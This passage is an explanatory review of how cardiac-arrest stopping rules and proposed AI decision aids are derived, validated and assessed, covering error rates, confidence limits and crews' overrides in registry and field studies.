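# When AI should stop, continue or hand back life-and-death decisions: the evidence from resuscitation

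## Stopping decisions after cardiac arrest and how their errors are counted

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The person loses consciousness, has no pulse and, without treatment, dies within minutes. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment, rescuers press on the chest to keep some blood moving and give breaths. Trained crews add drugs such as adrenaline and, for some heart rhythms, electric shocks. CPR is meant to keep the person alive until the heart starts beating effectively again, which doctors call return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC). ROSC may not last. *Factors associated with the decision to terminate resuscitation early*, a 2019 hospital study, counts it as sustained only if it lasts at least 20 minutes without further chest compressions.

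Many patients who regain a heartbeat still die. *Duration of cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for adults with in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Okubo, Komukai and colleagues, 2024) covers 348,996 adults whose hearts stopped in US hospitals. Of these patients, 66.9% regained circulation, after a median of 7 minutes of CPR, but only 22.6% left hospital alive. Survival is lower outside hospital. *Development of a national consensus guideline for termination of resuscitation* (Smyth, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that English ambulance services attempted resuscitation in over 34,400 cases in 2022. In 25.8% of cases the patient reached hospital with a heartbeat, and in 7.8% the patient was alive 30 days later.

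Most resuscitation attempts fail, so someone has to decide when to stop. Termination of resuscitation is the decision to end CPR because survival seems too unlikely. Since the 1990s, researchers have published stopping rules, which are short lists of criteria derived statistically from past cases. Crews can use them alongside their own judgment. Developers have begun to build AI models for the same purpose, and the record of the older rules is the best available guide to how such advice can fail.

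### Two moments at which treatment may stop

During CPR, teams decide within minutes whether to stop. When patients in the US registry did not regain a pulse, teams stopped after a median of 20 minutes, and the middle half of attempts lasted 14 to 30 minutes. In England in 2022, ambulance crews declared 58.3% of patients dead at the scene and took 15.9% to hospital with CPR still under way. Practice depends heavily on law and local policy. Most British ambulance services require crews to seek senior advice before stopping CPR on a patient who has no pulse but whose heart still shows electrical activity. Japanese crews may not declare death at the scene unless the signs are unmistakable, such as rigor mortis, so they take nearly everyone to hospital, as *Reevaluating basic life support termination criteria using post-arrival data* (2026) describes.

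The other stopping decision comes days later, in intensive care. A patient's heart may be beating while they remain in a coma because the brain went without blood for too long. Doctors use reflexes, brain-wave recordings, blood tests and scans to estimate the chance of recovery. If the outlook seems poor, they may propose withdrawing life support, such as ventilation. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after cardiac arrest, attributes most deaths from brain injury in these patients to withdrawal after a prediction of poor outcome. It advises doctors to wait until at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has ended before they combine the test results. Resuscitation Council UK's summary of the 2025 European guideline likewise asks for two or more unfavorable findings at 72 hours or later, and for doctors to discuss prognosis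 and withdrawal separately.

Doctors often withdraw life support sooner than that. Lagebrant, in *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, analyzed 1,829 patients from TTM2, a large trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life support from 36% of them. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours when doctors had done the trial's formal assessment of prognosis and 53 hours when they had not. Some of the early withdrawals were probably appropriate, because doctors more often had a reason other than brain injury when they had not done the assessment.

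Nobody can reverse either decision once it has taken effect. When compressions stop, blood stops reaching the brain, and the damage soon becomes too severe for restarting to help. CPR has an exception, called autoresuscitation or the Lazarus phenomenon, in which circulation returns by itself after the team has stopped. In *Autoresuscitation (Lazarus phenomenon) after termination of cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Gordon, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) found 63 reported patients with a known outcome, of whom 22 survived to leave hospital, 18 of them with good brain function. This does not mean that a patient has a one-in-three chance of recovery, because doctors publish striking cases and nobody knows how many go unreported. Gordon and colleagues do not consider the event rare, though, since in surveys 37% to 50% of intensive-care or prehospital emergency physicians had encountered it. They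 recommend observing the patient and the heart monitor for at least 10 minutes after stopping, while the new British guideline asks crews to wait five minutes before formally recognizing death.

Almost all patients die after doctors withdraw life support. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes an intensive-care cohort from 2022 to 2026 in which doctors withdrew treatment from 69 patients because of their prognosis, and 68 of them died in hospital. These deaths cannot confirm that the predictions were right, because withdrawal itself causes death (the self-fulfilling prophecy).

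### What continuing costs

Continuing resuscitation can do harm too, so a policy of never stopping would not be safe. The most obvious harm is to ambulance crews. CPR is hard to do in a moving vehicle. *Resuscitation on the go* (2026) notes that crews often give compressions standing or sitting without a restraint. In US data cited in *Survival After Intra-Arrest Transport vs On-Scene Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Children* (2024), driving with lights and sirens was associated with 2.9 times the odds of an accident.

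Transport may also leave the patient worse off. In *A Comparison of Chest Compression Quality* (2016), the median share of compressions at the correct depth was 75.7% on the scene and 14.0% during transport. Continuing resuscitation and taking the patient to hospital are therefore different recommendations, although many stopping rules treat them as one. A patient who still has a chance of survival may do better if the crew continues resuscitation on the scene.

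Continuing a futile resuscitation also prolongs dying. Smyth, Brown and colleagues interviewed 14 relatives of people who had died after resuscitation attempts. The relatives were surprised at how long the attempts lasted, and some found the length distressing. But they also needed to know that the crew had done everything possible, so a shorter attempt would not necessarily have been kinder. In intensive care, the equivalent harm is days of invasive treatment for someone who cannot recover.

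Continuing a resuscitation ten minutes too long does real harm, but a family can recover from it. Stopping too soon is irreversible, because a patient who would have lived dies. Much of the debate about decision aids is over how many unnecessary continuations are acceptable to avoid one wrong stop.

### What a decision aid can do

A decision aid is anything that advises on this choice. It can recommend stopping, recommend continuing for now, or defer, which means it makes no recommendation and hands the decision to a person. A recommendation to continue is provisional, because the question can be asked again in five minutes with more information.

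The oldest and simplest aid is a fixed rule. The most studied, the universal termination of resuscitation rule, recommends stopping when the crew did not witness the arrest, gave no shock and saw no ROSC. A crew can apply it from memory, and the same facts always produce the same answer. A trained model instead learns from past patients how to combine many measurements, usually into a probability of death, and someone must choose the probability at which it recommends stopping. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 review, includes such models for stopping decisions before the patient reaches hospital.

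In *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4, a language model of the kind used in general-purpose chatbots, sixteen facts about each of 713 cardiac arrest patients in a Swiss intensive care unit and asked it to predict death in hospital. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that if one picks at random a patient who died and a patient who survived, the model rates the one who died as more at risk about 85% of the time. Established medical scores did about as well. This measure does not show how many survivors a hospital would lose if it acted on the predictions. To find that number, one has to choose a risk cut-off and count the survivors whom the model rates above it.

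### The four cells

An aid can recommend stopping or continuing, and the patient can die or survive, so there are four possible results. Studies in this field usually code death as the "positive" outcome, as Laurie Morrison, a leading researcher on stopping rules, recommended. A true positive is then a patient for whom the aid recommends stopping and who dies. A false positive is a missed survivor, meaning that the aid recommends stopping but the patient survives, or would have survived with continued treatment.

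Smyth, Gunson and colleagues (2024), in *Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, worked this out for seven rules. For the universal rule, their meta-analysis pooled the results of 19 earlier studies covering 369,631 cases. In those studies, researchers applied the rule on paper to patients whose outcomes they already knew. The table gives the result for 1,000 patients when 8% survive, roughly the European average.

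| | Patient dies | Patient survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends stopping | 574 correct stops (true positives) | 10 missed survivors (false positives) | 584 |
| Rule recommends continuing | 346 futile continuations (false negatives) | 70 survivors kept (true negatives) | 416 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who die for whom the aid recommends stopping, here 574 of 920, or 62%. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom it recommends continuing, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Specificity falls whenever the aid recommends stopping for someone who could live, so it is the figure to look at first. The American Heart Association calls it the most important property of a test that predicts a poor outcome, because a false prediction could lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have recovered.

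The 346 futile continuations result from the rule's caution. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues estimate that they would amount to 11,900 futile journeys a year in England, at an avoidable cost of £4.7 million. That is about £396 for each patient who dies after transport instead of at the scene. The rule would send 41.6% of patients to hospital, almost exactly the share that English crews already take (41.7%), so it isn't clear that adopting it would save any journeys.

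The figures in both columns of the table are uncertain. The certainty of the evidence is rated very low, and the 95% confidence interval for missed survivors runs from 5 to 15 per 1,000. Several of the underlying studies took place where crews were already stopping resuscitation early, so some of the 574 stops counted as correct may have involved people who could have lived.

This table does not count deferrals. An aid that defers on every difficult patient could miss very few survivors among the rest, so its error rates mean little unless its developers also report how often it deferred and what happened to those patients.

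### One error, three percentages

The universal rule wrongly calls treatment futile for 10 people, who make up 12.5% of the 80 survivors, 1.7% of the 584 patients for whom it recommends stopping, and 1.0% of all 1,000 patients. All three percentages are correct, and any of them could appear in a paper as the "false-futility rate" or "miss rate."

Errors as a share of survivors measure the danger to someone who could live. One in eight such people would lose their chance if crews always followed the rule. For a paramedic who has just received a recommendation to stop, the relevant figure is errors as a share of stop recommendations. This is also the figure to compare with the customary 1% threshold for futility, which concerns the survival chance of the patient being treated. Errors as a share of all patients are mainly useful to a service planning for a year's cases. This figure is always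 the smallest of the three, so it makes an aid look safest.

The three also behave differently when survival improves. From the cells that Smyth, Gunson and colleagues give for higher survival rates, one gets:

| Survival | Missed survivors per 1,000 | Share of survivors | Share of stop recommendations | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 12 | 12.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
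| 12% | 15 | 12.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The share of survivors hardly moves (the dip at 10% comes from rounding), because it is simply one minus specificity. The share of stop recommendations depends on the survival rate as well. If s is the survival rate, it equals

s × (1 − specificity) ÷ [s × (1 − specificity) + (1 − s) × sensitivity].

A 2025 international survey, cited in *Emergency total extracorporeal life support versus standard advanced cardiac life support* (2026), found that survival ranged from 3.1% to 20.4% across different places. With the sensitivity and specificity above held fixed, the formula gives an error rate among stop recommendations of about 0.6% at the lowest survival rate and 4.9% at the highest. This is only an illustration, because sensitivity and specificity would probably shift too. But it suggests that an unchanged rule can look safe where few patients survive and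 become unsafe as care improves.

Even specialists can confuse the denominators. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues write that the universal rule would miss 1.0% "of survivors," but their table shows 1.0% of all patients. Their next sentence correctly gives one missed survivor per 100 resuscitation attempts. They add that a paramedic who attends three arrests a year would miss a survivor about once in 33 years. But across the 34,000 attempts a year that they assume for England, the same rate would miss 340 of the roughly 2,700 survivors.

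*Reducing the futile transportation of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (House, Gray and McMeekin, 2018), a smaller English study, tested a different rule on 2,139 patients whom crews had taken to hospital. The rule recommended stopping for 832 of them, of whom three survived. Those three are 0.4% of the stop recommendations, about 0.9% of survivors and 0.14% of all patients. The universal rule's 12.5% is a share of survivors, so the matching figure is 0.9%, and using 0.4% instead would greatly exaggerate the gap between the rules. The matching figures still favor the newer rule, but the study left out everyone for whom crews had stopped resuscitation at the scene.

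### When "sensitivity" means the opposite

Some meta-analyses of the same stopping rules code survival, rather than death, as positive, which swaps sensitivity with specificity. Their "sensitivity" is the share of survivors for whom the rule recommends continuing, which is specificity as defined above. The universal rule in the worked example would then have a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 62%, and a "false positive" would be a recommendation to continue treating a patient who will die, instead of a recommendation to stop treating one who would survive. Someone who reads that a rule has 97% sensitivity might think it identifies nearly every patient who will die, when it means the rule recommends continuing for 97% of those who would survive.

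In studies of patients in a coma, a positive result usually predicts a poor neurological outcome, and many of these studies count survival with severe disability as poor. In those studies, a false positive is a patient who would have regained independence, and predicting a poor outcome for someone who would have survived with severe disability counts as correct. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues left out rules that predict neurological outcome partly because patients, families and communities differ in how they value survival with severe disability. The quickest way to check a paper is to find which patients it counts as false positives before reading its percentages.

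## Registry studies: rules derived from past cases

A cardiac arrest registry is a database in which ambulance services or hospitals record the same facts about every resuscitation attempt, such as who saw the collapse, what rhythm the heart was in and whether the patient left hospital alive. To make a stopping rule, researchers search these records for facts that separate survivors from patients who died. They combine the most useful facts into a few criteria, check that the rule would have ended resuscitation for no more survivors than they are willing to accept, and then test it on patients whose records they did not use to make it. Nearly all the evidence on the accuracy of stopping rules comes from studies of this kind.

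### How thirteen survivors produced the basic rule

The universal rule goes back to a small study in Toronto. Verbeek, Vermeulen and colleagues (2002), in *Derivation of a Termination-of-resuscitation Guideline for Emergency Medical Technicians*, reviewed 700 adults whom ambulance technicians had treated without help from advanced paramedics. The technicians had automated defibrillators and had to take every patient to hospital unless death was obvious. The researchers could therefore find out what happened to 662 of the patients, of whom 13 survived.

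The team started with facts that a crew knows before leaving the scene: whether a bystander or the emergency crew saw the arrest, whether a bystander gave CPR, whether the defibrillator gave a shock, and whether the patient had any ROSC, however brief. They dropped bystander CPR and bystander witness because neither made a detectable difference to survival. They put the other three into a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each fact is associated with survival when the others stay the same. ROSC before transport was associated with 45.5 times the odds of survival, a shock with 6.9 times, and an arrest seen by the crew with 4.4 times. They left out response time because ambulance services do not reliably record how long a crew takes to reach someone on an upper floor, and because the effect of a long delay already shows up in whether crews can shock or restart the heart.

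Of the 626 patients who never regained a pulse at the scene, two survived (0.3%), which is below the customary 1% threshold for futility. But both had received shocks, and one left hospital with good brain function. The team's rule therefore recommends stopping only when the patient has had no ROSC before transport, the defibrillator has given no shock, and the crew did not witness the arrest. Applied to the same 662 patients, it recommended stopping for 425, none of whom had survived.

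The rule recommended continuing resuscitation for all 13 survivors, but 13 is too few to establish perfect specificity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 75.3% to 100%, so the rule could still recommend stopping for about a quarter of survivors. (The paper swaps this interval with the much narrower one for the share of the 425 stop recommendations that were correct.) Rules also tend to perform better on the patients they were derived from than on new ones, and Verbeek and colleagues asked for theirs to be tested on new patients before anyone used it.

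### The basic, advanced and universal rules

*Validation of a rule for termination of resuscitation in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Morrison, Visentin and colleagues, 2006) reports that test in 24 Ontario ambulance services. Crews treated 1,240 patients as usual, and the researchers worked out what the rule would have recommended. It would have recommended stopping for 776 patients, of whom four survived (0.5%), and the share of patients going to hospital would have fallen from 100% to 37.4%. The rule would have recommended continuing for 37 of the 41 survivors, a specificity of 90.2%. It therefore missed about one survivor in ten, even though 99.5% of its stop recommendations were right.

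The team designed the study to measure how often a recommendation to stop was wrong. According to Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018), a structured appraisal of the paper, they calculated that they needed 773 patients, based on a survival rate below 1%. When about 3% of patients survive, a study of that size includes few survivors, so its estimate of specificity is imprecise. The confidence interval for 37 out of 41 survivors runs from roughly 77% to 97%. Rotering, Trepels-Kottek and colleagues (2016), in *Adult "termination-of-resuscitation" (TOR)-criteria may not be suitable for children*, give an interval of 88.4% to 91.8%, which is roughly the result of using all 1,240 patients in the calculation instead of the 41 survivors.

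Paramedics with advanced training give drugs and manage the airway, so their patients might need a different rule. *Derivation and evaluation of a termination of resuscitation clinical prediction rule* (Morrison, Verbeek and colleagues, 2007) used records of 4,673 Ontario patients treated by such paramedics, of whom 239 survived. In this larger group, a bystander witness and bystander CPR did predict survival, with odds ratios of 2.0 and 2.8, so the advanced rule adds both to the basic criteria. Neither rule would have stopped resuscitation for any survivor, but the advanced rule would have stopped it for only 30% of patients, compared with 48% under the basic rule. The ROSC criterion alone would have kept resuscitation going for 236 of the 239 survivors, because they had ROSC before reaching the ambulance.

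*Validation of a universal prehospital termination of resuscitation clinical prediction rule* (Morrison, Verbeek and colleagues, 2009) then compared the two rules on 2,415 new patients. The advanced rule recommended stopping for 743 and the basic rule for 1,302, and no one in either group survived. Because the basic rule would have avoided more journeys to hospital with no apparent loss of life, the team proposed it as a universal rule for crews at any level.

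| Rule | Recommends stopping when all of these hold | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No ROSC before transport; no shock; emergency crew did not witness the arrest | Crews with a defibrillator but no advanced training |
| Advanced | The basic criteria, and also no bystander witness and no bystander CPR | Advanced paramedics |
| Universal | The same three criteria as the basic rule | Crews at any level |

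A US validation in 2008 produced similar results with more survivors. Five of the 2,592 patients who met the basic criteria survived, and none of the 1,192 who met the advanced criteria did. Those five were 1.3% of all 392 survivors. The investigators had again set a 1% limit on misclassification, and Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018) for the paper notes that they calculated they needed only 192 patients to test the advanced rule.

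### The rules in other places

Other ambulance services did not reproduce these near-perfect results. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues found 43 studies of stopping rules for use outside hospital, covering more than 1.1 million cases in 11 countries. None was a randomized trial, and all but three analyzed existing data. Fifteen studies derived 20 rules, and 33 tested 17 rules on outside data. Seven rules had been tested enough times to pool the results.

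| Rule | Tests pooled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 19 | 63% | 88% |
| Basic | 6 | 66% | 81% |
| Advanced | 17 | 27% | 96% |
| Goto 1 | 2 | 46% | 93% |
| Marsden | 2 | 42% | 97% |
| Shibahashi 1 | 2 | 30% | 96% |
| Petrie | 2 | 21% | 98% |

The basic and universal rules have the same criteria but apply to different crews. Many papers had confused the two, so Smyth, Gunson and colleagues re-sorted the studies before pooling their results. Patients treated by basic crews less often regain a pulse or develop a rhythm that a shock can treat, so more of them meet the criteria, including some who later survive.

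None of the seven rules reaches a specificity of 99%, and the ones that come closest recommend stopping for few of the patients who die. The advanced rule recommends stopping for about 4% of survivors, compared with 12% for the universal rule, but it also recommends continuing for nearly three-quarters of the patients who die. It becomes less useful as more bystanders give CPR, because it recommends continuing for every patient who receives bystander CPR, which in England is now close to 70% of cases. The two Japanese rules, Goto 1 and Shibahashi 1, use the patient's age, which British equality law would forbid.

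Results vary widely between the studies behind the pooled figures. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest termination of resuscitation (TOR) rules* (Lauridsen, Allan and Greif, 2024), a draft review for the international committee that assesses resuscitation evidence, lists the raw counts from recent tests. The universal rule missed none of 113 survivors in an Icelandic study and 657 of 3,287, or 20%, in a study of several Asian countries. The advanced rule missed 9 of 3,501 survivors in a European study and 385 of the same 3,287 Asian survivors. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and local practice probably explains part of them. Where crews must take nearly everyone to hospital, as in Japan, and set off early, more survivors will regain a pulse only after arrival, and a rule that relies on ROSC before transport will classify them as hopeless.

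### Why a better ambulance service loses more survivors

The universal rule would stop resuscitation on about one in eight people who would otherwise survive, whatever the survival rate, so a service that saves more people would also lose more by following it. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues estimate the loss at one survivor in every 100 resuscitation attempts at 8% survival, one in 83 at 10% and one in 67 at 12%.

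In England, the 340 missed survivors a year at 8% survival would become 408 at 10% and 510 at 12%. Total survivors would also rise, to about 4,100 at 12% if no one followed the rule. Better care would therefore still be well worth having, but following the rule would reduce the gain from each improvement.

This calculation assumes that specificity stays the same as survival rises, but that depends on who the new survivors are. If volunteers with defibrillators reach patients sooner, more patients will receive a shock, the rule will recommend continuing for them, and specificity will rise. If hospitals get better at saving patients who arrive without a pulse, for example with heart-lung machines, the new survivors will be people for whom the rule is liable to recommend stopping. Lauridsen and colleagues advise services to test a rule locally and retest it as survival changes.

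Whether the rule meets the 1% standard of futility also depends on the survival rate. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues count errors as a share of all resuscitation attempts, and by that measure the rule just passes at 8% survival. As a share of stop recommendations, errors calculated from the pooled sensitivity and specificity stay under 1% only where fewer than about 5% of patients survive. Survival in Ontario was that low when researchers derived and first tested the rule, at 1.9% in the Toronto study and 3.3% in the 2006 validation.

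Where to set the ceiling is a moral choice that data cannot settle. The European Resuscitation Council has argued that even a success rate under 1% can justify an attempt. In a health-economic model of Singapore cited by Lauridsen and colleagues, ending CPR for every patient who met the rule would cause 31 more deaths per 10,000 patients than never stopping, and would save about $400,000 for each year of healthy life lost.

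### Modelling 29 rules on English patients

The most direct test for a modern service comes from the PROTECTeD project, the British study behind the new ambulance guideline. Smyth, Brown and colleagues applied 29 published rules to the English registry. Four of them (Marsden, Goto 1, a Korean rule and an American one) recommended continuing for 99% of survivors but stopping in fewer than 10% of cases. Three others recommended stopping for between 45% and 55% of survivors. The team concluded that existing rules would not help paramedics decide whether to take a patient to hospital.

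The team could use only patients whom crews had taken to hospital with CPR under way, because for the rest they could not tell who might have survived. That makes the test unusually hard. Crews had already stopped resuscitation for many of the patients for whom any rule would correctly recommend stopping, which lowers the share of stop recommendations. The test also left out patients who had regained a pulse at the scene, who are the survivors easiest to identify with a rule. The poor results therefore show how the rules perform when crews are still in doubt, which is when a paramedic would want advice, but not how they would perform across all cardiac arrests.

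### A rule for children

Adult rules do badly on children. In one study listed by Lauridsen and colleagues, the basic rule would have recommended stopping resuscitation on 440 of 1,097 children who survived. Shetty, Ren and colleagues (2024) therefore derived a new rule for children in *Derivation of a clinical decision rule for termination of resuscitation*, using 21,240 cases from the US registry CARES, in which 11.0% of the children survived. Their method shows how researchers now derive such rules, which Verbeek's team did with data on 13 survivors.

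They built the rule on cases from 2013 to 2019 and tested it on cases from 2020 to 2022, during the pandemic, so that the test patients might differ from the original ones. They gave the model five possible predictors: who witnessed the arrest, bystander CPR, the first heart rhythm, whether the cause was drowning or electrocution, and sustained ROSC. They then removed bystander CPR because its weight fell to zero under LASSO, a form of logistic regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so eliminates weak predictors.

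The result was still a formula that gives each child a probability of death. To turn it into a checklist, the team needed a cut-off above which the rule recommends stopping, and they chose 98.37%. The published weights give these probabilities:

| Child's situation | Estimated probability of death |
|---|---|
| Unwitnessed, no electrical activity in the heart, not drowned or electrocuted, no sustained ROSC | 99.0% |
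| The same, but the emergency crew witnessed the arrest | 98.2% |
| The same, but a bystander witnessed the arrest | 98.0% |
| The same, but the child drowned or was electrocuted | 97.7% |
| The same, but the heart had electrical activity that a shock cannot treat | 96.6% |
| The same, but the child had sustained ROSC | 84.1% |

Only the child in the top row is above the cut-off, so the formula reduces to four yes-or-no criteria that must all hold. The researchers had aimed for a specificity of at least 99%, but the rule reached 97.83% on the cases they built it from. With any higher cut-off, the top row would also have been excluded and the rule would never have recommended stopping. On the later cases the specificity was 99.14%, and 99.8% of stop recommendations were correct.

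Crews had ended resuscitation at the scene for 14% of the children. When Shetty and colleagues left those children out, their model ended up with the same four criteria and performed almost as well. They also derived a stricter version that adds the absence of bystander CPR and predicts either death or survival with severe brain damage. Lauridsen and colleagues still advise against stopping rules for children, because no one has tested the new rules on outside data.

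### The ten-minute rule in hospital

Hospital staff often reach a patient within moments and know more about the person, so researchers have derived separate rules for arrests in hospital. The best known, from around 2000, is the UN10 rule. It recommends stopping when nobody witnessed the arrest in person or on a monitor, a shock cannot treat the first rhythm, and ten minutes of chest compressions have not brought ROSC. Of the 1,077 patients used to derive the rule, 119 met the criteria and none of them survived. In a validation study at a single hospital, 269 patients met the criteria and three of them survived (1.1%).

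Petek, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamination of the UN10 Rule to Discontinue Resuscitation During In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the rule on data from 96,509 patients at 716 US hospitals. Of the 15,838 who met all three of its criteria for stopping resuscitation, 1,005 (6.3%) survived, 754 of them without severe brain damage.

Better overall survival explains only a little of this. Survival to discharge was 15.0% in the early validation and 19.4% in the US registry. If the rule had kept its original sensitivity and specificity, that rise would have increased survival among patients who met the rule for stopping from 1.1% to about 1.5%. The rest came from a fall in specificity from 99.1% to 94.6%. Petek and colleagues mention changes in treatment since the 1990s as a possible reason. They also note that some hospitals may have been using the rule to end resuscitation, which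 would make it look more accurate than it is.

### Searching 53,864 rules

In 2025, a Scandinavian team instead used a computer to test every possible combination of six facts that staff can know at the bedside: age, first rhythm, whether anyone witnessed the arrest, whether the patient was on a monitor, whether the patient was in intensive care, and how long CPR had lasted. The team tested the resulting 53,864 rules on 9,863 Danish patients and kept those that recommended stopping for more than 10% of patients and had a false-positive rate below 1%. Five rules met both criteria, and they performed similarly on 12,781 Swedish and 1,308 Norwegian patients. Testing on patients from other countries matters even more here than after a regression, because some of so many candidate rules will look safe by chance.

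The best rule recommends stopping when nobody witnessed the arrest, the patient was not on a monitor, the first rhythm was asystole (no electrical activity), and CPR has lasted at least ten minutes. The main difference from UN10 is that UN10 also recommended stopping for patients whose hearts showed organized electrical activity without a pulse.

The rule recommends stopping in 11% of arrests and has a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but sources differ on what the 0.6% is a share of. The researchers' summary describes it as 6 wrong predictions per 1,000 cases. Taken literally, that would be 6 errors in 110 recommendations to stop, or about 5.5%, nearly as bad as UN10 in the US data. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, treats the 1% limit as a share of the patients who meet the rule. By the usual statistical definition, a false-positive rate is a share of survivors.

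The confidence interval, 0.3% to 0.9%, suggests the usual definition, in which the rate is a share of survivors. Its width implies a group of roughly 2,600 people, which is a plausible number of survivors but far fewer than all 9,863 Danish patients and more than twice the 1,100 or so for whom the rule recommended stopping. If that is right, the rule recommends stopping for about 6 in every 1,000 survivors, and about 1.5% of the patients for whom it recommends stopping would have lived. That is much better than UN10 did in the United States and slightly worse than the 1% standard of futility. Stocker, who summarized the study for emergency physicians, likes the rule as a reference but doubts how well it applies in the United States, since all the data are Nordic.

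### The minute at which a rule applies

Each of these rules also depends on how long resuscitation has lasted, although some state this only indirectly. If the Toronto technicians' defibrillator advised no shock, their protocol was to give one minute of CPR and check again, and after three such checks in a row they had to leave for hospital. "No ROSC before transport" could therefore mean no ROSC after only a few minutes of treatment. For paramedics who stay at the scene for twenty minutes, it means that a much longer attempt has failed and the patient has a worse outlook.

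Once a patient has had a shock or any ROSC, the universal rule can never again recommend stopping for that patient. As time passes, the group for whom it recommends stopping can therefore only shrink, and so can the number of missed survivors. Waiting also means more minutes of CPR for patients who will die anyway.

*Longer-Duration Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Does Not Improve Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, an EMJ news summary of the large US study by Okubo and colleagues, reports that the chance of survival fell from 22% after one minute of CPR to less than 1% after 39 minutes. By the usual 1% standard, ten minutes is far too early to give up on an average patient. A rule that stops at ten minutes therefore needs other criteria to identify patients whose chances are much worse than average, and UN10's criteria did not do this well enough in the US registry.

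In *Modification of termination of resuscitation rule with compression time interval*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) tried to add time to the basic rule, using data from 1,827 patients in Korea. They looked for a number of minutes of chest compressions after which patients who met the rule could be expected to die, but could not determine one. The basic rule was right in 98.4% of its stop recommendations, but it recommended stopping for 11.7% of survivors.

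### What past cases cannot show

Registry studies of the early rules compared them with taking everyone to hospital, as Ontario's basic crews did but few Western services do now. In one study that Smyth, Gunson and colleagues cite, the advanced rule recommended transport for 94% of patients in a service whose crews took only 54%. Following the rule would have sent more patients to hospital, but no one can tell from the records whether those additional patients would have benefited or whether the crews had been right to stop.

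Researchers are also limited to the data in the registry. Smyth, Brown and colleagues could not model another 14 rules because the English registry lacks some of the measurements those rules need, such as carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which reflects how much blood CPR is moving. The US registry has no record of how well staff performed compressions. A crew at the scene may know that a patient was frail or had refused resuscitation, but the published rules do not include either fact.

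The records also cannot show which patients might have lived if crews had not stopped resuscitation. Shetty and colleagues left those patients out, which checks whether they distort the rule but cannot show whether any of them would have lived.

Finally, these studies apply rules to the records of patients whose care is already over. In practice, a crew might misremember a criterion, disagree with the recommendation or give in to a family's plea. Of the 43 studies that Smyth, Gunson and colleagues found, only one, a Canadian trial with 954 cases, observed crews using a rule during real resuscitations.

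## Field studies: rules compared with clinicians' own decisions

Registry studies assume that crews do exactly what a rule recommends. Morrison, Eby and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation trial of the basic life support termination of resuscitation rule*, tested this by giving Ontario crews the basic rule and recording what they did. Before the study, crews took every patient to hospital, and earlier work suggested that the rule would reduce this to 37% of patients.

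Of 2,421 cardiac arrests, 953 were eligible. The rule recommended continuing resuscitation for 367 patients, and crews took all of them to hospital, where 44 survived. It recommended stopping for the other 586. Crews stopped for 388 of them and took 198 to hospital, all of whom died. The share of patients taken to hospital therefore fell to 59%. Full compliance with the rule would have lowered it to 38.5%.

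Morrison and colleagues report that crews applied the rule correctly in 79% of cases. That figure includes the 367 patients for whom the rule recommended what crews had always done. When the rule recommended stopping, which was new, crews overrode it 34% of the time.

Crews gave 241 reasons for the 198 overrides: the family was distressed, the hospital was close, the patient was young, or the arrest had happened in a public place. Age and distance to hospital can affect the chance of survival, but a family's distress does not. Crews and supervising doctors both rated their comfort with the rule at a median of 5 out of 5, but they could override it.

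### What zero errors can prove

The rule did not recommend stopping for any of the 44 survivors, so its specificity was 100%. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 100%, so the results are compatible with a rule that recommends stopping for 8% of survivors.

If a rule misses a share p of survivors, the chance that it misses none in a study with n survivors is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5% and n is 44, that chance is about 10%, so a rule that misses one survivor in 20 would look perfect in about one in ten such studies.

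If a study of n cases records no errors, the true error rate, p, could still be as high as about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the study would have only a 5% chance of recording no errors. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 44 survivors, the limit is 6.8%. The published interval is slightly wider because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

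The same formula shows how many survivors a study would need, with the rule recommending continuing for every one of them:

| Share of survivors missed is below | Survivors needed | Attempts needed at 5% survival | Attempts needed at 8% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,200 | 750 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 | 3,750 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 | 37,500 |

A single missed survivor would raise the 300 to about 475. The figure in the last row exceeds a year's resuscitation attempts in England. In the 2007 study that derived the advanced rule, neither rule missed any of 239 survivors, but even that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.3%.

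Of the 586 patients for whom the rule recommended stopping, 388 died after crews stopped treating them, so their deaths don't show whether the recommendation was right. Only the 198 patients whom crews kept treating provide a test of it, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for their survival. Using all 586 patients in this calculation would give a misleadingly low limit of 0.5%. If 1.5% of the other 388 could have lived, crews stopped too early for about six people, and the rule's specificity would be 44 out of 50, or 88%, which is the pooled figure for the universal rule in registry studies.

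The patients for whom crews overrode the rule weren't a random sample, however. Some were younger than usual or close to a hospital, so they may have had better chances than the patients for whom crews stopped, yet none survived. That makes six a pessimistic estimate. A service that forbids overrides loses its most direct way of finding out whether a rule is wrong.

### Overrides in other services

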